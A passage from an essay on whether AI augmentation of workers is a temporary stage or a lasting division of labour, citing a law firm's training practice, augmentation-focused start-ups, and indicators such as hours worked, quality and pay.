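A law firm in Anthropic's interviews kept people involved for a different reason, to develop junior lawyers' judgment. AI could already draft some of the firm's legal documents, work that used to train juniors, so the firm now has junior and senior lawyers review the AI's drafts together. This takes more of the seniors' time than checking the drafts alone. It makes sense only if the firm expects to need experienced lawyers in ten years, so the firm is in effect assuming that legal work won't be fully automated by then.

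A few start-ups say their purpose is augmentation. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025, promising to build systems that collaborate with people rather than only autonomous ones. Its first product, Tinker, released that October, lets researchers and developers adapt existing models to their own needs. This gives specialists more control over how a model behaves, but a customer could just as easily use Tinker to train an agent that works alone. Humans&, whose founders include former researchers from Anthropic and xAI, raised $480 million in January 2026 to build AI that helps people work together. It had not yet released a product, so the funding reflects investors' hopes and doesn't show whether customers prefer AI that assists them.

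### Telling a stage from a division of labour

McCrory told Axios that Claude struggles most with the most complex tasks people give it, which makes human direction more valuable (*Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse*, 2026). Axios added that the need for people could be a bottleneck that slows the gains from AI or a "force multiplier" that keeps everyone employed. Only what happens as the models improve can distinguish the two, because at any one moment the work stops in both cases when the person leaves.

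| What to measure over several years | If augmentation is a passing stage | If the division of labour lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Human time spent on each task of the same kind and difficulty | Falls towards zero | Levels off |
| Quality when nobody takes part | Catches up with the team's | Stays below the team's |
| Total hours of paid work in the occupation | Fall | Hold up, as people take on more or harder tasks |
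| Pay of experienced people who direct agents | Rises at first, then falls | Stays high |
| Employment where AI now complements workers | Follows the automated occupations down | Stays flat or grows |

The first row alone doesn't show whether people still have work. Suppose ten accountants each spend an hour on a client's file, and better software cuts this to 20 minutes. The firm could serve three times as many clients with the same ten people, or the same clients with three or four. Time per file falls equally in both cases, so only the total hours show whether the accountants still have work. Those hours depend on how many more clients want an accountant at the new price.

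The Stanford Digital Economy Lab already tracks employment by age and exposure to AI in its *Canaries dashboard* and plans monthly updates, so a decline that spread to experienced workers should show up there fairly soon. Anthropic could report how many rounds of conversation people need with each new model to produce the same kind of blog post or spreadsheet. Changes in pay will be harder to detect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have so far seen employers adjust hiring rather than base salaries, and their figures leave out bonuses and shares, which a company might use first to reward someone who is good at directing agents.

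The fall in junior hiring could also make pay a misleading measure of AI's effects in a few years. If companies train too few beginners now, experienced people will become scarce and their pay may rise, even if AI is steadily taking over their work. A high salary for a 45-year-old lawyer in 2032 might mean that her judgment is still needed alongside AI, or only that firms trained too few lawyers in 2026.
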